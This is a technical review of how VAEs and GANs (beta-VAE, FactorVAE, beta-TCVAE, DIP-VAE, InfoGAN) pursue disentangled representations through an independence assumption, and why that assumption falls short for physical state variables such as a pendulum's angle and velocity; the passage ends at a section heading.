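# Disentangled representations and the independence assumption in VAEs and GANs, and why they fall short for physical concepts

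## The idea that data come from a few independent factors

In a disentangled representation, each number corresponds to one of the underlying quantities that produced the data. Researchers have mostly tried to learn such representations without labels, using generative models such as variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs). To do so, they usually assume that the underlying quantities are statistically independent.

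The goal is to describe data made of many numbers, such as video of a swinging pendulum, with a few underlying factors. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of physical systems, including a rigid rod on a pivot. Each pendulum clip lasts one second and has 60 frames, according to *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026). *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) gives the frame size as 128 by 128 colour pixels, which makes 49,152 numbers per frame and almost three million per clip. Yet two numbers fix the pendulum's state at any moment, its angle and its angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing).

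A disentangled description of the video would have one number that changes only with the angle and another that changes only with the angular velocity. A description that stores the sum and difference of these two quantities is entangled, because a change in the angle alone alters both numbers. It still carries exactly the same information, and the angle can be recovered by adding the two numbers and halving the result.

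The factors of variation are the underlying quantities that vary across a dataset and determine each observation. The rod's length and mass also affect its motion, but they are the same in every clip, so they are not factors of variation in this dataset. A latent is one coordinate of the compressed description that a model learns. The model's encoder, usually a neural network, turns an observation into latents, and its decoder turns latents back into an observation.

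The prior is the distribution that the model assumes for its latents before seeing any observation. In a VAE, as Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, describe it, the designer typically fixes the prior in advance as a bell curve of equal width in every direction, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder. Such a prior is factorised, meaning that it is a product of one distribution per latent:

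p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ)

The latents are independent under this prior, but the factors in the data may not be, so their distribution need not match the prior.

Physicists could use such representations to find state variables, the quantities that physical laws relate to each other. Chen and colleagues point out that most data-driven methods assume these variables are already known. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network has learned, wanted latents that a person could read and change one at a time. Yoshua Bengio, in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), thought that separating the factors would mean having "almost solved the learning problem", since a new task could then use the few latents relevant to it.

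### Barlow's factorial codes

The assumption of independence is older than deep learning. Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that relays along the sensory nerves recode messages from the senses to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. Barlow compared this recoding to a morning paper that leaves out last night's sunset, which readers assume happened anyway. He also likened it to Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson's view that concepts and laws of nature serve "economy of thought".

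His smallest example has two nerve fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two others, X and Y, leaving it. In a given moment each fibre either fires or stays silent. That makes four possible inputs and four possible outputs, with 24 reversible ways of pairing them. Barlow's rule gives the commonest input the cheapest output, in which neither fibre fires, and the rarest input the most expensive one, in which both do. Only two of the 24 codes satisfy it. He considered the case in which both inputs are infrequent and B hardly ever fires without A. He gave no frequencies, but these illustrative ones fit:

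| Input | How often | X fires | Y fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 81% | no | no |
| A alone | 9% | yes | no |
| A and B together | 9% | no | yes |
| B alone | 1% | yes | yes |

Fibre A fires 18% of the time and B 10%. If they were independent, they would fire together 1.8% of the time, but they fire together 9% of the time. After the recoding, X and Y each fire 10% of the time and fire together 1% of the time, which is the product of their individual frequencies. Knowing whether X fired therefore doesn't help predict whether Y fired. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, called this kind of representation factorial, meaning that the frequency of any combination is the product of the individual frequencies.

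Y repeats B, but X fires when A and B differ. X therefore signals a relation between the two inputs, and Barlow stressed that nobody could understand such a fibre from its response to either input alone. This matters for physical concepts too, because the independent description of the messages does not have a separate number for each of the fibres that physically enter the relay, A and B.

Barlow wanted independence because it makes learning easier. To learn whether an event predicts food, an animal has to know how often that event happens anyway. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) noted that when the elements of a representation are independent, the probability of any logical combination follows from the individual probabilities. With 20 on-off elements, the animal needs 20 frequencies instead of one for each of more than a million combinations. In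 *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) added that independent elements let the animal form associations with combinations of elements as well as with single ones.

Barlow and his co-workers proposed finding such a code by minimising the sum of its elements' entropies. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a variable is. The sum is never less than the entropy of the whole message, and the two are equal only when the elements are independent. A reversible code doesn't change the entropy of the whole message, so reducing the sum brings the elements closer to independence. In the table above, the sum falls from 1.15 bits for A and B to 0.94 for X and Y, which is the entropy of the pair, so it cannot fall further. The difference between the sum and the entropy of the whole message is the total correlation, which some later VAEs penalise directly.

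By 2001 Barlow had given up part of this view. Roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves feed about a billion neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, so the brain does not seem to be saving on neurons, and Barlow concluded that the best code depends heavily on what it is for. He still thought dependences between elements should be absent or easy to obtain, but he expected a fully factorial code to be very hard to achieve with so many elements. Hinton and Zemel had already shown in 1994 that autoencoders, networks in which a decoder must reproduce the encoder's input, can learn factorial codes.

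### Linear independent component analysis

Barlow valued independent elements for their usefulness. Engineers working on signal separation had a different aim, which was to recover sources that really exist, and independence was their clue. The standard illustration is the cocktail-party problem, as in Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*. Two people speak at once, and two microphones in different places record them. If s₁ and s₂ are the voices, the recordings are

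x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

where the weights depend on how far each microphone is from each speaker. With known weights this is school algebra. Without them, the task is to find four weights and two voices from two recordings, and it looks hopeless until one adds the assumption that the voices are independent. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear transformation that makes the resulting components as little dependent as possible.

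Hyvärinen and Oja give an example with two independent sources, each spread evenly between −√3 and √3. Plotted against each other, the sources fill a square. The mixtures x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ fill a parallelogram. They are no longer independent, because when x₁ reaches its maximum, both sources must be at theirs, and that determines x₂. The edges of the parallelogram point along (2, 2) and (3, 1), the two columns of mixing weights, so one can work out the mixing from the shape and undo it. Real algorithms need a method that depends less on sharp edges, but they also use the shape of the joint distribution.

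Gaussian sources, which follow a bell curve, produce no such shape. The joint density of two independent Gaussians of equal variance depends only on s₁² + s₂², so the plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, and the rotated coordinates are also independent. ICA software normally starts by whitening the recordings, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Only a rotation then remains unknown, and if the sources are Gaussian, the data contain no information about it.

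For non-Gaussian sources, independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1) equally often. Their correlation is zero, yet if one variable is −1, the other must be 0. ICA uses the stronger condition to choose the rotation, which zero correlation leaves undetermined. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, as the central limit theorem suggests, so an algorithm can look for the rotation that makes its outputs least Gaussian.

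Sources can still be separated if only one of them is Gaussian. This follows from a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. Skitovich published separately in 1953: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda (2018) recount in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* how Comon used it. Suppose there are two sources, of which only s₁ is Gaussian, and an algorithm has found two independent outputs, y₁ and y₂. By the theorem, the non-Gaussian source s₂ can appear in only one output, say y₂. Then y₁ = as₁ and y₂ = bs₁ + cs₂. If b were not zero, the outputs would be correlated through s₁, so b must be zero and each output contains a single source.

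The data don't determine the order of the voices. They also don't determine each voice's original loudness or sign, because any rescaling of a source can be cancelled by rescaling its weights. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to harmless changes like these. Hyvärinen lists the conditions for linear ICA: independent sources, non-Gaussian distributions, and a mixing matrix that is square and invertible (so there are as many microphones as speakers).

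Hyvärinen describes sources as independent if they come from physically separate things that do not interact. For example, the voices of two guests chatting with different people at opposite ends of the room are nearly independent. If the guests talk to each other instead, their voices are dependent, because each tends to fall silent while the other speaks, even though either could speak at any time. ICA may still separate their voices, since in practice it often works quite well on components that are far from independent.

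### From ICA to deep learning

In the pendulum video, a pixel changes colour as the rod sweeps past and then changes back, so its value cannot be a weighted sum of angle and velocity. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, noted that ICA's aim resembled their own, but doubted that a linear transformation could connect truly independent factors to complex real-world data. Deep networks can represent nonlinear mixing, but ICA's guarantee does not hold for it.

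The field later took its working assumption from their review, which says that different factors "tend to change independently of each other in the input distribution" and that most factors usually stay the same from one real-world input to the next. They were thinking of scenes in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials combine to make an image, with shadows falling across everything. It seems natural to want separate parts of the description for the lamp and the chair.

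Besides independence, Bengio and colleagues list other general assumptions about the world. One is sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. Another is that factors have simple dependencies on each other, "seen in many laws of physics". This last assumption is in tension with independence. If a law relates current to voltage, the current can be predicted from the voltage, so the two are not independent.

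### Separately variable and statistically independent

The words "in the input distribution" matter because statistical independence is a property of a dataset. It means that, among these particular observations, knowing the value of one factor gives no information about the value of another. This differs from saying that the factors are separately variable, which is a claim about the world that someone could change one factor while leaving the others as they are.

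Factors that can vary separately may still be correlated in the data. Träuble and colleagues open with the example of body height and foot length. We can imagine a person's feet being longer without the person being taller, but tall people usually have long feet because hidden common causes, such as age and sex, tend to increase or decrease both together. A model trained on pictures of ordinary people might therefore encode a single "size" instead of two separate factors.

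The measured correlation between height and foot size depends on who is in the sample. In *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults*, the correlation between height and footprint measurements reached 0.79 when men and women were pooled, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.59 among men alone and 0.51 among women alone, both below even the weakest pooled correlation of 0.61. Men tend to be taller and to have longer feet, so pooling the sexes strengthens the correlation. *Pediatric foot anthropometry and its correlation with growth assessment* reports a correlation of 0.65 between foot length and height in 389 children. A researcher could even remove the dependence by recruiting as many tall people with small feet as with large ones, without any change in human anatomy.

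Independent factors also can't always be controlled separately. If two people's voices were Gaussian and equally loud, the sum of the voices and their difference would be independent, but neither speaker could change the sum without changing the difference.

The pendulum has the same problem in a less obvious form. An experimenter can vary its angle and angular velocity separately by releasing it from any angle with any push. But suppose every clip shows it swinging with the same energy. It moves fastest at the bottom and stops for an instant at each end, so the angle determines the speed, and only the direction of motion can still vary. Angle and angular velocity are then far from independent, even though their correlation over whole swings is zero because the motion is symmetric, as with Hyvärinen's four points.

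## How beta-VAE and its successors penalise dependence between latents

The VAE objective pulls the latents towards a factorised prior, whether or not the factors in the data are independent. β-VAE strengthens this pull, and most of its successors strengthen only the part that reduces dependence between latents.

### One training step

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained VAEs with ten latents on black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. In each training step, the encoder first takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. These define a Gaussian distribution for that latent, and the ten Gaussians together form the posterior q(z|x), the encoder's description of the image.

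The training program then draws a value for each latent by taking a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and computing z = μ + σε. This keeps the randomness outside the network, so the program can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would change the outcome. The decoder turns the ten values of z into the probability that each pixel is white. The reconstruction score is log p(x|z), the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the actual image.

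An ordinary autoencoder would need nothing more. A VAE also subtracts the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is never negative. The result is the evidence lower bound:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over draws of z. It is a lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the log probability that the whole model gives to the image. The shortfall is the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the exact one that follows from the decoder and the prior.

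When the prior for each latent is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each latent contributes

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

to the KL term. This is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent with those values for every image carries no information, since its distribution never changes. To record something about the image, the encoder has to move the mean or narrow the distribution, and both cost something. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the cost is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or about 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

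### What β changes

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1. It derives this objective from the problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. β is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, so a larger β penalises information in the latents more heavily.

At β = 4, the latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 costs 3.27 nats instead of 0.82. To be worth using, it has to make the image about 26 times as probable, where 2.3 times would have been enough before. Training usually settles on a compromise. As an illustration, suppose the decoder is fixed, z = 4/3 reproduces the image best, and the reconstruction loss is 1.5 times the average squared distance of z from that value. The best choices for the encoder are then:

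| | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 1 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.54 | 1.73 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.23 |

The change reduces the KL divergence by 0.59 nats but worsens the reconstruction term by 1.19, so it raises the total loss when beta is 1 and lowers it when beta is 4.

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a larger beta encourages disentanglement because it tightly limits the information the latents can carry, which forces the model to find the most efficient description of the data. If at least some of the factors are independent, they expected this description, under a prior with independent latents, to give those factors separate latents. They did not promise to separate factors that depend on each other, which could stay entangled in the remaining latents.

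dSprites, a dataset made to test the idea, contains 737,280 images of a heart, an oval or a square in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. Every combination appears exactly once, so the factors are exactly independent. With β = 4, two latents encoded horizontal and vertical position and one encoded size. Rotation used two latents, which seemed to encode its cosine and sine. In the plain VAE, every latent but one mixed at least two factors.

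They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the latents which factor they had held fixed across pairs of images. Its accuracy was 99% with β = 4 and 62% with a plain VAE. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) ran the same kind of test on the same images in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. But they got about 81% for both models, and reached 96% only when they raised β to 60.

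β has no standard value. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for dSprites, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for celebrity photographs. The latents were entangled if β was too low or too high, and high values also blurred the reconstructions and lost factors that change only a few pixels. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) still describes this trade-off. Higgins and colleagues also warned that independent latents are not necessarily disentangled, since ICA can produce independent components that match none of the factors.

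### What the KL term contains

For a single image the posterior is already a product of separate Gaussians. Dependence between latents shows up only across the dataset, in the aggregate posterior q(z), which is the average of the posteriors of all the images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out how a penalty on individual images affects it. The KL divergence is the average of log [q(z|x) / p(z)]. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by q(z), and by the product of the separate distributions q(zⱼ) of the latents, gives

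log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏q(zⱼ)] + log [∏q(zⱼ) / p(z)]

Averaged over all images and all draws of z, this becomes

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The last term separates into one piece per latent only because the prior is factorised.

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and latents, or how much knowing the latents reduces uncertainty about which image they came from. Suppose one latent's means follow a Gaussian with variance 0.75 across the dataset, and its σ is 0.5 for every image. The variances 0.75 and σ² = 0.25 add up to 1, so the latent's overall distribution matches the prior and the third term is zero. The average KL divergence is ½(0.75 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), which is 0.69 nats or one bit, and all of it is mutual information. If the other latents are independent of this one, a larger β penalises only mutual information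 here.

TC(z) is the total correlation, which is zero in Barlow's codes. For two Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 gives −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats, while a correlation of 0.1 gives only 0.005, so weak dependence is penalised very little. The third term measures the mismatch between each latent's overall distribution and its prior, regardless of the other latents.

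If I, TC and D stand for the three terms, the methods subtract these penalties from the reconstruction score, with β, γ, λ and C as adjustable settings:

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| VAE | I + TC + D |
| β-VAE | β(I + TC + D) |
| AnnealedVAE | γ × the distance of (I + TC + D) from a target C |
| FactorVAE | I + (1 + γ)TC + D |
| β-TCVAE | I + βTC + D |
| DIP-VAE | I + TC + D + λ × a penalty on the latents' covariances |

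### AnnealedVAE

Burgess and colleagues replaced beta-VAE's fixed penalty on the KL divergence with a target, C, that they raised during training. On dSprites they raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and set γ, the weight on deviations from C, to 1,000 so that the KL divergence stayed close to the target. The method's name, AnnealedVAE, comes from *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

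When the limit is tight, the latents can hold only what improves the reconstruction most. On dSprites that is position, because a shape drawn a few pixels off gets many pixels wrong. As the limit rises, extra precision about position helps less and less, until recording another factor helps more. To check this, Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true factors instead of the images and let it learn how much noise to add to each. Below 5 nats, only the two position factors carried any information. Size joined them at around 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8.

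Identifying one of 737,280 images takes ln(737,280) ≈ 13.5 nats, so the mutual information cannot be higher. At least 10 of the 23.8 nats in the KL divergence must therefore come from its other two terms, so limiting the KL divergence only loosely limits the mutual information.

On a coloured version of dSprites, the full method learned separate latents for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, plus three for colour. Its reconstructions and the originals were hard to tell apart by eye. The evidence is pictures from trained models, without scores across repeated runs.

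### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, objected to penalising the mutual information between image and latents more than a VAE already does. They argued that a heavier penalty makes reconstructions worse and can leave too little information in the latents to recover the factors. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty only on total correlation.

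The total correlation is hard to compute. The aggregate posterior for dSprites averages 737,280 Gaussian distributions, and training would have to evaluate all of them for every sampled code (one set of latent values). Drawing samples is much easier. Kim and Mnih encode a batch of images and draw a code for each one. They then shuffle each latent separately across the batch, so a code may have its first latent from one image and its second from another. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each latent but removes any dependence between them.

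A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If D is the probability it assigns to a code being real, then D/(1 − D) estimates how many times as common that code is among real codes as among shuffled ones. The average logarithm of this ratio over real codes estimates the total correlation. For two standard Gaussian latents with a correlation of 0.8, a perfect discriminator would give the code (1, 1) a 72% chance of being real and the code (1, −1) a 3% chance. The VAE trains alongside the discriminator to lower the estimated total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

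On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged a disentanglement score of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. Both models captured position and size but did poorly on rotation, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih also tested them on 3D Shapes, 480,000 images of an object in a room that vary in the object's shape, size and colour, the viewing angle, and the colours of the floor and wall. Their best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE reconstructed the images slightly better. The best runs of each model separated all six factors, but across many runs both did poorly on shape and size.

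Kim and Mnih call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for disentangling independent factors. If no latent depends on the image, the total correlation is zero but the representation is useless. The total correlation is also zero if only one latent depends on the image, even when that latent mixes several factors.

β-TCVAE, from Chen, Li and colleagues, has an equivalent objective but no discriminator. To estimate q(z) for a sampled code, it adds up the densities that the posteriors of the M images in the current batch give to that code, and divides by M times the number of images in the dataset. This estimate tends to be too low. If the posteriors hardly overlap, only the code's own image contributes, and the result is too small by a factor of M. In return, the method needs no second network and no extra settings.

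The split also let them test which part of the penalty matters. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, so they concluded that the useful weight to adjust was the one on total correlation. Across β-TCVAE models with different values of β, lower total correlation went with better disentanglement. The relation was weaker for β-VAE, which is expected if a high β also removes information. β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods they compared, but about half its runs on dSprites could still do poorly. Every run used the same objective, so the random starting point of training must account for much of the result.

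Researchers still use and revise the total-correlation penalty. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies β-TCVAE to simulated fluid flows, and *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) uses VAEs with the penalty as baselines on simulated experiments. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits the total correlation into further terms, some of which measure dependence between groups of latents instead of single ones. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) describes another revision from 2025, which generalises the penalty to one on partial correlation.

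### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues' DIP-VAE (short for "disentangled inferred prior") avoids estimating total correlation by pushing the covariance matrix of the latents towards that of the prior, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A batch of images is enough to estimate the latents' covariance, which is the average covariance of the noise the encoder adds plus the covariance of the encoder's means across images. The noise is independent for each latent, so any correlation between latents must come from the means.

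DIP-VAE-I constrains the covariance of the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II constrains the covariance of the sampled latents. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every mean towards 1, which keeps all the latents in use. When there are more latents than factors, this can split one factor over several latents, whereas DIP-VAE-II lets an unneeded latent consist of noise. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-II scored 0.53 on Kumar and colleagues' own disentanglement metric, close to the 0.55 of β-VAE with β = 60, and had about 30% less reconstruction error.

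Covariance misses some kinds of dependence, such as the dependence between a pendulum's angle and angular velocity when it always swings with the same energy. If two latents encoded these quantities, scaled to unit variance, the covariance penalty would be zero, but FactorVAE and β-TCVAE would penalise their dependence.

### Overlap instead of independence

*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) argues that β has little direct effect on independence and mainly controls how much the encodings of different observations overlap.

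Their argument starts by separating the KL divergence into a part that involves the prior and a part that involves the entropy of the posterior, which measures how spread out it is. β multiplies both. Multiplying log p(z) by β amounts to replacing the prior with p(z)^β, which for a Gaussian is, apart from a constant, another Gaussian that is narrower by a factor of √β. The narrower prior makes no real difference, because the encoder can shrink all its outputs and the decoder can enlarge them again. After this rescaling, what remains is

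β-VAE objective = VAE objective + (β − 1) Σⱼ ln σⱼ + constant

The extra term favours wide posteriors. It does not depend on the posterior means, so it cannot directly encourage independent latents. *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior* (Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson, 2017) had earlier rewritten the objective in a related way, as a standard bound with a different prior plus some further terms.

Adding a second image, for which the best value of z is −4/3, to the fixed-decoder example above shows the overlap growing with β. At β = 1, the two images' encodings are centred on 1 and −1 with standard deviation 0.5, and they share about 5% of their area. At β = 4, the centres are 0.57 and −0.57, the standard deviation is 0.76, and the shared area is 45%.

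If two encodings overlap, the same z can come from either image, and the decoder has to produce one output for both. The reconstruction error is small only if the images look alike, so training tends to place similar images next to each other. Burgess and colleagues observed this with images of a single blob that varied only in position. A plain VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, and small changes in a latent sometimes made the blob jump. With β = 150, the model used two latents, and the blob moved smoothly.

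With too little overlap, the latents become a lookup table in which neighbouring values are unrelated, and with too much, they carry almost no information about the image. This would explain why intermediate values of β work best.

Overlap does not explain why a latent should line up with a single factor. Mathieu and colleagues proved that if the prior is a Gaussian of equal width in all directions and the encoder is Gaussian, rotating the latents does not change the β-VAE objective, as long as the decoder reverses the rotation. In the three-part split, a rotation can move the penalty from total correlation to the mismatch with the prior. For example, two standard Gaussian latents with a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of 0.51 nats, and each matches the prior. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These are independent, but their variances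 are 1.8 and 0.2 instead of 1, so their mismatches with the prior are 0.11 and 0.40 nats. The mismatches add up to the same 0.51 nats, and the mutual information does not change.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE would favour the rotated pair because they penalise total correlation more heavily. This would be the wrong choice if the original, correlated pair were the true factors. If the latents match the prior exactly, every rotation has zero total correlation, so these two methods can't distinguish between rotations either.

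Mathieu and colleagues averaged results over 100 trained networks on dSprites and found that raising β with the usual prior did not improve disentanglement. Priors that do change under rotation did better, both Gaussians with a different width for each latent and products of heavy-tailed distributions, which are non-Gaussian like the sources required for ICA. The finding about β conflicts with the large gain Higgins and colleagues had reported. One possible reason is that scores varied greatly between runs. Another is that the proof lets the encoder's noise be correlated between latents, whereas standard encoders add it to each latent independently, so β can still affect the axes indirectly.

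*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) examines what happens when the overlap becomes too great. It proves that, in a model with a linear encoder and decoder and only Gaussian distributions, training with any β above 1 drives the mutual information between latents and factors to zero. In the fixed-decoder example, some information survived at β = 4 because the reward for accuracy was fixed. Vu and colleagues' decoder also learns how noisy its own output is. As reconstructions get worse, its noise estimate rises, which lowers the reward for accuracy and makes the latents even less useful.

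Adding a separate penalty on squared reconstruction error, with weight λ, stops the reward for accuracy from falling to zero. On the image benchmarks dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real, this penalty kept the latents informative over a much wider range of β. It limits information loss but adds no new pressure towards independence.

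## How InfoGAN ties latent codes to generated images

β-VAE and its successors push an encoder's latents towards independence. In a generative adversarial network (GAN) the latents are independent from the start, because the training program draws each one separately at random. But nothing in an ordinary GAN's objective gives any single latent a recognisable effect on the image. InfoGAN adds a reward for codes that a network can recover from the image, although recoverable codes need not be the true factors.

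### The game between generator and discriminator

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving D's judgements and changing G so that D gives its images a higher probability:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

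The first average is over real images and the second over draws of z. The best discriminator against a given generator, as Chen, Duan and colleagues explain in *InfoGAN* (2016), is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, this gives 75%. Once the two distributions match, D outputs 50% for every image and G cannot improve further.

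How well the generator G does against a discriminator depends only on which images G produces and how often. Suppose its input z consists of two independent standard Gaussian numbers, and G uses one for the slant of a handwritten digit and the other for its width. If z is rotated by 45 degrees before it enters G, the rotated numbers are still independent standard Gaussians. The new generator therefore produces the same images with the same frequencies, and no discriminator can tell the two generators apart, even though each number in z now changes both slant and width.

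### Recovering the code from the image

InfoGAN splits the generator's input into noise z and a short list of codes c, which are meant to capture the main factors. The codes are sampled from a factorised prior, so they are exactly independent, whereas a VAE only approaches independence. This independence conflicts with the data if the true factors are correlated. A generator with one code for height and another for foot length would generate too many tall people with small feet, and the discriminator would penalise it.

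Splitting the input is not enough, because the generator could ignore c and make all its images from z. Chen and colleagues therefore reward the mutual information between the codes and the image x = G(z, c):

I(c; x) = H(c) + E[log P(c|x)]

H(c) is the entropy of the codes, and P(c|x) is their true distribution given the image, which is too hard to compute. InfoGAN replaces it with the output of another network, Q(c|x). The average of log P(c|x) exceeds the average of log Q(c|x) by a KL divergence, which is never negative, so

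I(c; x) ≥ E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)

In each training step, the program draws z and c, and G makes an image from them. Q takes the image and outputs a distribution over possible codes. The score is the log probability that this distribution gives to c. This requires no human labels because the program chose c. Training adjusts both Q and G to raise the score, and λ sets its weight relative to the GAN objective. Q shares most of its layers with D, so it adds little computation.

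InfoGAN generates an image from a code, recovers a code from that image and compares it with the original code, whereas a VAE compares an image with its reconstruction. InfoGAN also rewards mutual information between codes and generated images. β-VAE penalises a slightly different quantity, the mutual information between codes and real images.

### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten equally likely categories, two continuous codes drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and 62 noise variables.

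The ten-way code has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If Q gave every category a probability of 10%, E[log Q] would be −2.30 and the bound would be zero. If Q always gave the right category a probability of 90%, the bound would be 2.303 − 0.105, or about 2.20. In a test with only the ten-way code, the bound quickly reached about 2.30, so Q could identify the category from the image almost without error. When an ordinary GAN was trained alongside a Q network but the generator was not rewarded for using the code, the mutual information stayed low.

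The categories mostly corresponded to digits. After matching each category to a digit, Chen and colleagues could use Q as a classifier with an error rate of 5%. One continuous code changed the digit's slant and the other its width. Both codes still had these effects when varied from −2 to 2, a much wider range than the one used in training.

The bound of 2.30 nats does not explain why the categories were digits, because ten levels of slant would give the same bound if Q could recognise them. The designers had also chosen a ten-way code, which suited MNIST because it has ten digits in roughly equal numbers. They chose five continuous codes for computer-generated faces and ten ten-way codes for celebrity photographs. In the photographs, one of the ten-way codes divided the direction of the face, a continuous factor, into steps.

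Kim and Mnih repeated the MNIST experiment and got less consistent results. In five randomly chosen runs, the continuous codes also changed which digit appeared, and several categories of the ten-way code could produce the same digit. Holding all the codes fixed and varying only the noise often changed the digit too. With three continuous codes instead of two, the continuous codes captured more information about the digit. A VAE is less sensitive to the number of latents because it can leave spare ones unused.

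### What recoverable codes leave open

Mutual information does not change when an invertible function remixes the codes, and some remixings also keep the codes independent. For standard Gaussian codes, any rotation does this. InfoGAN's two continuous MNIST codes are spread evenly over a square, which a 45-degree rotation would not preserve, but other remixings do. One such remixing rotates each point around the centre by an angle that shrinks with distance from the centre and reaches zero before the edge. The points remain evenly spread, so the remixed codes are still independent. A generator that remixes its codes this way before using them makes the same images with the same mutual information, but one code can now change slant and width together. This is a case of a general impossibility theorem about learning factors from independence alone.

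*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) attributes InfoGAN's reasonable results to details of its implementation. The mutual information of a continuous code has no upper limit, since a perfectly recoverable number carries infinitely many digits. To keep the objective finite, they model Q as a separate Gaussian of fixed width for each code. When they let Q learn correlations between the codes, training became unstable and disentanglement fell to the lowest possible score. But with fixed widths, log Q is the total squared error of Q's estimates, apart from constants. Rotating Gaussian codes does not change that total, so this restriction cannot identify the right axes either.

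How much the image changes along each latent might help identify latents that match single concepts. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) took a model with one latent for wall colour and another for floor colour, and rotated the two latents. The latents remained independent, but each now changed both colours. They then moved along one latent and used an image-recognition network to measure the total change in the image. The total was lowest when the latents lined up with the two colours. They therefore trained GANs to make each code's effect simple and, on some datasets, local to one part of the image. Simplicity and locality are assumptions about what people find easy to interpret, and a physical quantity need not satisfy them. Temperature, for example, could change the whole picture.

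### Judging by eye

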